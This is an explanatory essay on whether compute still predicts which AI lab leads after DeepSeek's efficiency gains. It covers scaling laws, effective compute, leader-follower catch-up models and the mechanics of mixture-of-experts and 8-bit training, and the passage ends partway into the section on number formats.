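# Whether Efficiency Gains by Compute-Constrained AI Labs Preserve Compute's Power to Predict Frontier Capability

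## What does it mean for compute to predict AI capability?

In AI, compute means the arithmetic that computer chips perform to train and run models. Over the past decade, models have generally grown more capable as developers used more compute to train them, and forecasters, investors and governments have come to use a lab's compute to judge what its models can do. Many people began to doubt this approach after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that US export controls bar from buying the best American chips, released a model called R1. DeepSeek (2025) advertised "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", then the leading American reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The research group Epoch AI later estimated, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though it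 called its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate".

DeepSeek had also reported, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17%, erasing about $600 billion in market value. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, attributed the fall to DeepSeek. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, described commentators and policymakers asking whether large-scale compute still mattered, and argued that it did. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, also rejected the view that DeepSeek had shown huge numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) said investors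 had decided "somewhat prematurely" that the link between scale and performance was broken.

The disagreement arose partly because "compute predicts capability" is ambiguous. It can mean that the lab with more compute will have the better model, or that a given amount of compute yields a given level of capability, no matter who uses it or when. DeepSeek's results have very different implications for these two claims. Knowing how analysts count compute and what they think it contributes to capability helps explain why.

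### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model used to process any one token. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about 2, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more.

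Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek added reinforcement learning: the model attempted many problems, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimated that the main part of this stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It counted 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, because V3's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, needs unusually large amounts of compute when the model generates text. It also had to guess how many problems DeepSeek used per step, and another plausible guess would halve the estimate.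 R1's total of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore uncertain in the reinforcement learning part, but most of it is pre-training, for which the estimate is reliable.

Analysts usually count only the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. A lab's R&D compute is larger because it also includes experiments and failed runs, and one measure can rise while the other falls. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who ranks labs by compute has to specify which measure they are using.

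### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a regularity that researchers find when they train a series of models of increasing size and plot the results: performance improves smoothly and predictably with compute, but each further step of improvement takes a multiplication of compute, not a fixed addition. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times more compute then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another factor of ten. Charts of compute therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten covers the same distance. If capability takes the place of loss on the vertical axis, the idealised picture is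 a straight line rising to the right.

The line holds for one way of building models. Better algorithms or better training data move it. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI describes such an improvement as a shift of the whole line to the left: every level of capability now takes less compute than before, by some factor. That factor is the efficiency multiplier. A technique that lets a lab reach the same capability with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Multiplying the compute a lab actually spends by the efficiency multiplier gives its effective compute:

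effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

A lab that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 2 gets the model that 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced under the old method. It can use the gain to match the old quality with less compute or to train a better model with the same compute. In January 2025, the public focused almost entirely on the savings.

This picture is simplified, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it treats the old and new lines as parallel. If a technique saves proportionally more compute at large scale than at small scale, no single multiplier describes its savings. Parallel lines are still enough to distinguish the two things that compute might predict.

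### Relative and absolute prediction

A relative prediction uses the ratio of two labs' compute at the same date to forecast which lab has the more capable model. An absolute mapping links a given amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, to a specific level of capability, without comparing labs. Laws that use training FLOP to decide which AI models they cover rely on this kind of mapping.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three labs each use the same amount of compute in two successive years. Capability is measured on a made-up scale where every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. Between the first year and the second, all three labs adopt better methods that multiply their effective compute by 10.

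| Lab | Training compute, both years | Score, year one | Score, year two | Rank, both years | Compute that the year-one rule would require for the year-two score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ FLOP | 120 | 130 | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| B | 10²⁵ FLOP | 110 | 120 | 2 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| C | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 110 | 3 | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The labs rank in the same order in both years, but the year-one estimate that a score of 110 takes 10²⁵ FLOP is wrong by a factor of ten for every lab in year two. The distance between Lab B and Lab C also stays the same, with Lab B reaching 120 in year two. A newspaper might miss this and report that compute had stopped mattering if it compared only Lab C's year-two model with Lab B's year-one model, which Lab C matches with a tenth of the compute.

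Some of the DeepSeek coverage compared models released at different times. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* notes that V3 shocked analysts by matching GPT-4 for a small fraction of GPT-4's reported cost. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. A longer interval gives a starker example. OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, and Epoch AI finds it substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

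The ranking in the table stays the same because, by assumption, all three labs receive the same multiplier at the same time. Real labs may receive different multipliers, or receive them at different times. A lab may keep a technique secret, be slow to adopt another lab's technique, or find that the technique works less well at its own scale.

### Measuring the frontier

Testing either prediction against real models requires a measure of capability that stays useful as models improve. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) don't, because models soon score near 100% and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks into one score as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

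The method comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability K, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. In the notation used here, the formula on Epoch AI's *Methodology* page is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 on the index should raise its score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, and gives a 90% interval for each model's capability.

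The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

The ECI suits this subject because the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes nothing about how capability depends on training compute or time, so the method does not build in any correlation between compute and ECI. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. However, developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.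 Most of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the index may overstate the capability of compute-constrained labs' models.

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the longest lead since then was o1's, at a little over three months. From data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them. At 14 points a year, a comparison between models released six months apart includes about 7 points of general progress.

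On this scale, the events of January 2025 look less dramatic, but they only partly support using compute to predict capability. Epoch AI scores o1 at 143 and R1 at 140, so OpenAI, with far more compute, was still ahead, by about as much as the frontier now advances in eleven weeks. Compute was a worse guide to how the other large American developers ranked against DeepSeek. Google and Anthropic each had tens of thousands of advanced chips, according to Just Security, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. But the best models Google and Anthropic had released by late January scored about 136 and 134. Anthropic passed R1 in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142, and Google passed it at the end of March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 145.

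Meta's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that compute predicts capability. Its largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took eleven times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, as Willison pointed out when V3 appeared. It scored 129 to V3's 133, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Meta's next generation, in April 2025, only matched V3, and by then R1 was well ahead of both. So Meta's large compute advantage did not by itself put it ahead, even with months to respond.

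### Why forecasters watch compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to run benchmarks on, because compute depends on buildings, chips and electricity that they can observe. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by combining a range for the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips) with a range for the length of the run (90 to 165 days). The evidence on cluster size included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. This reasoning doesn't require access to the model, so it can also be applied to models that don't exist yet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Epoch AI forecast that it would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

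Such estimates are coarse. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the two high figures gives a total more than four times that from the two low ones. The estimates can distinguish a lab from a rival with a tenth of its compute, but they are far too imprecise to rank two labs of similar size.

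## Why would efficiency gains leave the ranking of labs unchanged?

A lab can use an efficiency gain either to save compute or to train a better model, so the gain helps labs with many chips as well as labs with few. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made this point with a small formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, more than a year before DeepSeek became famous. They adapted the model from work by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on techniques that save training data.

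### Access and performance effects

In the model, money buys compute and compute produces performance:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is what a lab invests in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is a direct measure of performance such as loss. The functions f_h and f_a stand for hardware prices and algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call the combined improvement compute efficiency, which is broader than the efficiency multiplier because it includes cheaper chips. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

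A rise in efficiency has an access effect: more actors can reach a given level of performance because doing so takes less investment. It also has a performance effect: each actor gets a better model for the same investment. Both effects describe the same shift in the scaling curve. The access effect is how far the curve moves left, and the performance effect is how far it moves up. If the whole curve moves, the shift that lets some actors reach old capabilities with less investment also lets others reach new ones.

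Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, and a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor crosses the threshold, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large investor is well past it. They cross in this order because, in this example, all three are on the same rising curve at every date, and whoever invests most is furthest along it.

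That conclusion rests on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. The first is that each actor's investment stays constant, but the largest investors have raised theirs fastest, which widens their lead. The second is that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, but leading labs have become secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 and said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The third is that actors use only the models they train themselves, but a lab can release a model's parameters or a spy can steal them, which helps actors that are behind. Heim and Pilz concede in a plain-language summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

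### The argument after DeepSeek

The concern in the 2023 paper was that leaders would hide their methods from followers. DeepSeek was a follower that published its methods, so leaders could read them. In *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, published in January 2025, Heim and Huang applied both effects to V3. They argued that the gains that let DeepSeek reach V3's level cheaply would probably let other companies build more powerful systems on larger clusters. They wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with export rules, and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

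Pilz and Heim made the same case in Just Security and added that V3's cost was unremarkable. If algorithms halve training costs every eight months and hardware gets cheaper too, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by then, roughly half of what DeepSeek reported. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, pointed out that leading labs might already have found similar techniques and kept them private, and that with more chips they could run far more experiments. Heim is an author of all these pieces and of the original model, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

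Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, which he called "compute multipliers": small ones of about 1.2x often, medium ones of about 2x sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x once in a while. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the American models of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much, and Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which makes DeepSeek's $5.6 million on trend at best.

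Amodei also explained that companies spend whatever they save on training an even smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much. He expected American companies to match DeepSeek's efficiency mainly through their own research, and to adopt any of its ideas that they had not already found. If he was right, the ranking depends less on copying than the 2023 model suggests, because a leader that makes its own discoveries at the normal rate doesn't need to learn much from a follower.

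Amodei's essay contains two qualifications that matter for ranking labs. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. If so, the labs differed far less in R&D compute than their individual training runs suggest. He also thought reasoning models had reached a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could afford to produce good ones, because reinforcement learning was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more, but until it did, total compute would be a poor guide to which company had the best reasoning model.

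Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on a country whose labs compete with his, and he gave no exact figure for Anthropic's costs. But the argument that efficiency gains leave the ranking unchanged doesn't depend on V3 having been on trend, because leading labs could use even a surprising technique once they learned of it.

### When would a follower overtake?

The argument becomes easier to test as an inequality. Suppose capability rises with effective compute, A × C, where A is a lab's efficiency multiplier and C its compute. Let P be the compute-constrained lab, or follower, and R the better-resourced lab, or leader. The follower has the better model only if A_P × C_P is larger than A_R × C_R, which is the same as

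A_P / A_R > C_R / C_P

A lab with less compute can overtake a lab with more only if its lead in efficiency exceeds the other lab's lead in compute. This is true however steeply capability rises with effective compute, as long as more effective compute always gives a better model.

Suppose a leader has ten units of compute, a follower has one, and the follower invents a technique that makes its compute three times as effective.

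| Stage | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 1 | 10 | 10× |
| Only the follower has it | 3 | 10 | 3.3× |
| Both have it | 3 | 30 | 10× |

The leader is ahead at every stage. While the technique is private, the follower closes about half the gap on a logarithmic scale, but the gap reopens fully when the leader copies the technique. Reaching the old frontier now takes 3.3 units of compute instead of ten, so any earlier mapping from absolute compute to capability is out of date. The follower has only one unit, so it still cannot reach that frontier.

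If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute made its training 12 times more efficient and kept the method private, it would lead by 12 units of effective compute to 10 until the leader copied the method and reached 120. To overtake the leader with discoveries of the sizes Amodei describes, the follower would need four medium ones, thirteen small ones, or one very large one plus a small further gain. The leader would have to be unaware of all of them at the same time.

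DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought his side was behind on efficiency. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that "we need twice the computing power to achieve the same results", and that a further twofold gap in data efficiency raised this to four times. If A_P/A_R is a quarter, a tenfold lead in compute becomes a fortyfold lead in effective compute. That is hard to reconcile with R1, which came close to o1 on perhaps a tenth of the compute, so his estimate is a poor guide to DeepSeek's position by January 2025.

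### Copying with a delay

Leaders don't copy instantly. They have to notice a technique, test it and train a model with it, and during that time the follower may find more. Suppose the follower's methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, and the leader invents nothing but adopts each of the follower's techniques d years late. After t years the follower's multiplier is 3^t and the leader's is 3^(t−d), so the follower's edge is

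A_P / A_R = 3^t / 3^(t−d) = 3^d

A delay of six months gives the follower an edge of 1.7, and a delay of a year gives it 3. To offset a tenfold compute gap, 3^d must reach 10, so d has to be about 2.1 years. The factor of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, which gives it as the best estimate for pre-training, with great uncertainty, and expects a higher rate once post-training methods count too. The result is sensitive both to this rate and to the size of the gap:

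| Compute gap | Delay needed at 3× a year | At 4× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10× | 25 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 30× | 37 months | 29 months | 18 months |

A lab whose methods improved tenfold a year would need only a six-month head start in methods to match a rival with three times its compute. The argument that efficiency gains leave the ranking unchanged is therefore much safer for large compute gaps than for small ones, and it weakens if algorithmic progress speeds up but copying does not.

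These delays are short because the assumptions favour the follower. Threefold a year is the pace of the whole field, including everything the leading labs discover, and the calculation credits all of it to one compute-constrained lab. A fairer version lets both sides invent. Say the follower's own discoveries multiply efficiency by g_P a year and the leader's by g_R, and each side gets the other's discoveries d years late. Each then has everything that is more than d years old, and differs only in its own recent work:

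A_P / A_R = (g_P / g_R)^d

If the two are equally inventive, the follower is only as efficient as the leader, however long the delay, and the leader keeps its full tenfold advantage. The follower does worse if the leader is more secretive. Suppose the two sides contribute equally to threefold annual progress, and the leader copies the follower's published discoveries within three months, while its own take a year to leak out. The leader is then about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower, and its tenfold lead in compute becomes a fifteenfold lead in effective compute.

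*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models knowledge that flows only from leader to follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month, about a tenth in the main scenario. This diffusion slows as the gap narrows and stops when the follower draws level, so it can never carry the follower past the leader. In the main scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, yet still needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. Gan chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, but the model's structure explains how a follower can stay close for years without taking the lead, because it learns fastest from the leader when it is furthest behind.

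### What can a lab with a tenth of the compute do?

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a follower might gain a large efficiency lead: inventing better methods faster than rich labs, replicating the rich labs' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each route matters only if it helps the poor lab much more than the rich one. The essay is about labs with roughly a tenth of the frontier's compute, which fairly describes several Chinese developers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

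A follower could pass the frontier only by inventing faster than the leaders, and there is a reasonable case that it might. A lab that is short of compute has to be efficient, and a risky idea that fails on a small training run costs less than one that fails on a huge run. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that export controls may even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing resources better.

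RAND replies that scarcity also limits experiments, and that if having less compute produced better ideas, poor start-ups would lead the field. The start-up comparison is weak, since start-ups lack much besides compute, but the point about experiments is strong. Epoch AI finds that labs spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because they have to check whether an idea still works at scale. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and suspect that this helped it find its efficiency gains. So a lab's efficiency (A) is not independent of its compute (C). Rich labs also pay more for talent, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice DeepSeek's even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models, and thinks rich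 labs are more likely to innovate faster than poor ones.

Brookings could still be right that scarcity makes engineers more inventive. But this would change the ranking only if they became inventive enough to overcome the compute gap and the leading labs were slow to copy the results.

Others can replicate an advance quickly. Academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. But a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not saved them much research. Compute-rich labs can copy too, particularly from rivals that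 release their models openly, and researchers move in both directions between compute-rich and compute-constrained labs.

Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs favours compute-poor labs more than any other route does. It weakly guesses that this narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. Combining routes might close the gap. If training on outputs were worth a factor of 4, a private lead in methods worth a factor of 2.5 would cover the rest, and that takes only ten months under the generous delay model. However, imitation moves a lab towards its rival's model, so the factor of 4 probably shrinks as the lab approaches the frontier.

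Epoch AI concludes that labs with less compute probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also says that labs with more compute can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed.

### A shrinking gap with the same leader

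The performance gap between labs can shrink even if their ranking stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that models trained on small fixed budgets will approach the best models in performance. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 every year with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. Both get the same gains from hardware and algorithms. The difference in loss grows and then shrinks towards zero, because each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less. The difference peaks a little over three years after the budgets diverge with the paper's main figures, and after about ten years with an older scaling law.

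The lab that spends more on compute still has the lower loss throughout. Under a scaling law in which the reducible loss (the part above the floor) is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute, a lab with ten times its rival's effective compute always has 30% less reducible loss. Shared efficiency gains of about ninetyfold, roughly four years' worth at threefold a year, would halve both labs' reducible loss and the difference between them, but the leader's would still be 30% lower.

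Whether such a difference matters depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the gap eventually disappears even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. On measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can persist or grow. If a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, the length a model can manage is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Suppose errors fall in line with reducible loss, and the follower can handle one-hour tasks. A leader with ten times the effective compute can handle tasks of 1.4 hours. After the ninetyfold shared gain, the figures are 2 hours and 2.9 hours, so the gap in task length grows from 0.4 to 0.9 hours even though the gap in error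 rates shrinks.

Fogelson and colleagues observe that the developer with more compute keeps some advantage at any given time, though it is "possibly infinitesimal". With an advantage that small, luck in training and noise in testing would often put the other lab first. Compute therefore predicts rank best on tasks that no model has come close to mastering. Pilz and colleagues give reading handwritten digits as an example of a performance ceiling. Software has been over 99% accurate at this since the early 2000s, so more compute improves results by almost nothing.

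### Conditions that need evidence

For the ranking to follow compute, four things have to be true of real labs:

- Techniques must spread to better-resourced labs, or those labs must find equivalents, before the follower's edge outgrows the compute gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* asserts that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, whereas *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a meaningful proprietary component in efficiency gains and infers that diffusion may be slower than people often assume.
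- Techniques must work at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that larger developers have gained more from algorithms than smaller ones. But *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that research may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, which would make the access effect larger than the performance effect.
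- No channel may give followers large gains that leaders cannot share. Epoch AI expects V3's main design changes to help even at unprecedented scales, but says that distillation largely produces an access effect.
- Leaders must turn their extra compute into better models.

Heim himself doubted that the last of these would hold in the short run. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although he put America's total compute at roughly ten times China's. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try as many designs. By the same logic, a country's advantage in chips mainly affects how many people and businesses can use AI, and only partly affects the quality of its best model.

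The inequality should compare the labs' R&D compute rather than their total compute. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, that is, running models for customers. If a leader has ten units of compute and uses 80% for deployment, while a follower has one unit and uses 40%, they have 2 and 0.6 units left for R&D. The leader then has only 3.3 times as much compute for building the next model, and a threefold efficiency gain that the follower kept private would almost cancel that lead.

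## How do mixture-of-experts designs and low-precision training save compute?

Money spent on training buys hours on chips, and the chips do the arithmetic that improves the model. A mixture-of-experts design increases the capability gained from each FLOP. Low-precision training uses shorter numbers, so chips perform more FLOP per hour. DeepSeek-V3 combined the two.

### How a mixture of experts works

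Most language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token uses all the parameters of every feed-forward network. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects, and they all train together as parts of one model.

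In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have this design. Each contains 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a token passes through such a layer as follows:

1. A small component called the router compares the token's current representation, a list u of 7,168 numbers, with a learned list e_i for each expert. The result is a score between 0 and 1, s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i).
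2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of these scores by their sum, which gives eight weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process u, and the layer adds everything together:

output = u + shared(u) + Σ g_i × expert_i(u)

Each expert in V3 has about 44 million parameters (three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048). With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, these experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. But each token uses only nine experts per layer, including the shared one, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts bring the active total to 37 billion. Using all 671 billion parameters as N in the formula C = 6 × N × D would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much.

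The router tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router more likely to choose it again, while experts that receive few tokens stop learning. Uneven loads also waste time, because the chips holding less-used experts have to wait for the busy ones. The older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. The weights g_i still come from the original scores.

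Adjusting each expert's bias by a fixed step works less well as the number of experts grows. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts per layer, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that with this many, the biases either overshoot or adjust too slowly. Moonshot's replacement, Quantile Balancing, uses the scores from one batch of tokens to calculate the bias that would give each expert an equal share of the tokens.

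### How much compute MoE saves

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The DeepSeek team concludes that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models match dense ones with an order of magnitude less compute. The Llama figure supports this, but Qwen takes only 1.6 times as much compute per token as V3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of MoE, because the three models also differ in their data and training methods.

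*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on K3's predecessor, describes a more controlled test. Moonshot trained small models that always used eight chosen experts and one shared expert per token, and varied only the number of experts available to choose from. Adding experts lowered the loss even though the compute per token stayed the same. Models with 48 times as many experts as they used per token reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than models with a ratio of 8, and 1.15 times less than models with a ratio of 32, the same as V3's. Each doubling of the number of experts therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 1.2. These are small or medium gains on Amodei's scale of compute multipliers, but the baseline was already an MoE model, so the total advantage over a dense model should be larger.

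In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded from 446 experiments at Tencent that a model can be too sparse. The best share of active parameters was 20–43% judged by loss alone, and 5–9% once they took cost into account. V3 activates 5.5% of its parameters, which is within the second range, but K2 activates only 3.1%. Tencent's result appears to conflict with Moonshot's because the two groups held different quantities fixed. Tencent fixed the total number of parameters, so its sparser models also used less compute per token. Moonshot fixed the compute per token and added parameters. Moonshot's result is therefore the relevant one for a lab short of FLOP, and Tencent's for a lab short of memory.

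### The costs in memory and communication

An MoE model does less arithmetic but still needs memory for every expert. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing one copy would take about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Training also requires memory for intermediate results and for the data that guide parameter updates, which brings the total to tens of terabytes.

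Because the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and found that communication would take about as long as computation. It therefore overlapped the two, so that chips worked on one group of tokens while the network moved data for another. It also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, because the links between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 within a server. Communication still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%.

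Faster arithmetic makes the communication bottleneck worse, because the network doesn't speed up with it. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) analyzed a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model running in 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. When the system handles many requests at once, moving data between experts takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic. They compress each token's representation before sending it. Halving its width halves the traffic, so the model can use twice as many experts per token without exceeding the original traffic. In tests on models of up to 95 billion parameters, this gave higher accuracy for the same number of FLOP. K3 uses the same idea, with a width of 3,584 instead of 7,168 and sixteen chosen experts instead of K2's eight.

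A lab that halves its FLOP with MoE may not halve its bill, because communication between chips also takes time. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on an MoE model with 519 billion parameters, describes systematic gaps between theoretical and actual training speed, caused partly by communication and uneven loads. Better hardware narrows the gap. Zhao, Deng and colleagues calculated that GB200 chips, with their much faster links, would cut the time for one exchange of data between experts from 121 to 7 microseconds. So a lab with the newest chips could run DeepSeek's design more efficiently than DeepSeek could.

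### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets the number's size, and the rest hold its digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven digit bits. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek chose for V3 has four exponent bits and three digit bits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875), so 1.3 is rounded to 1.25. Its largest number is 448, and its smallest positive number is about 0.002.

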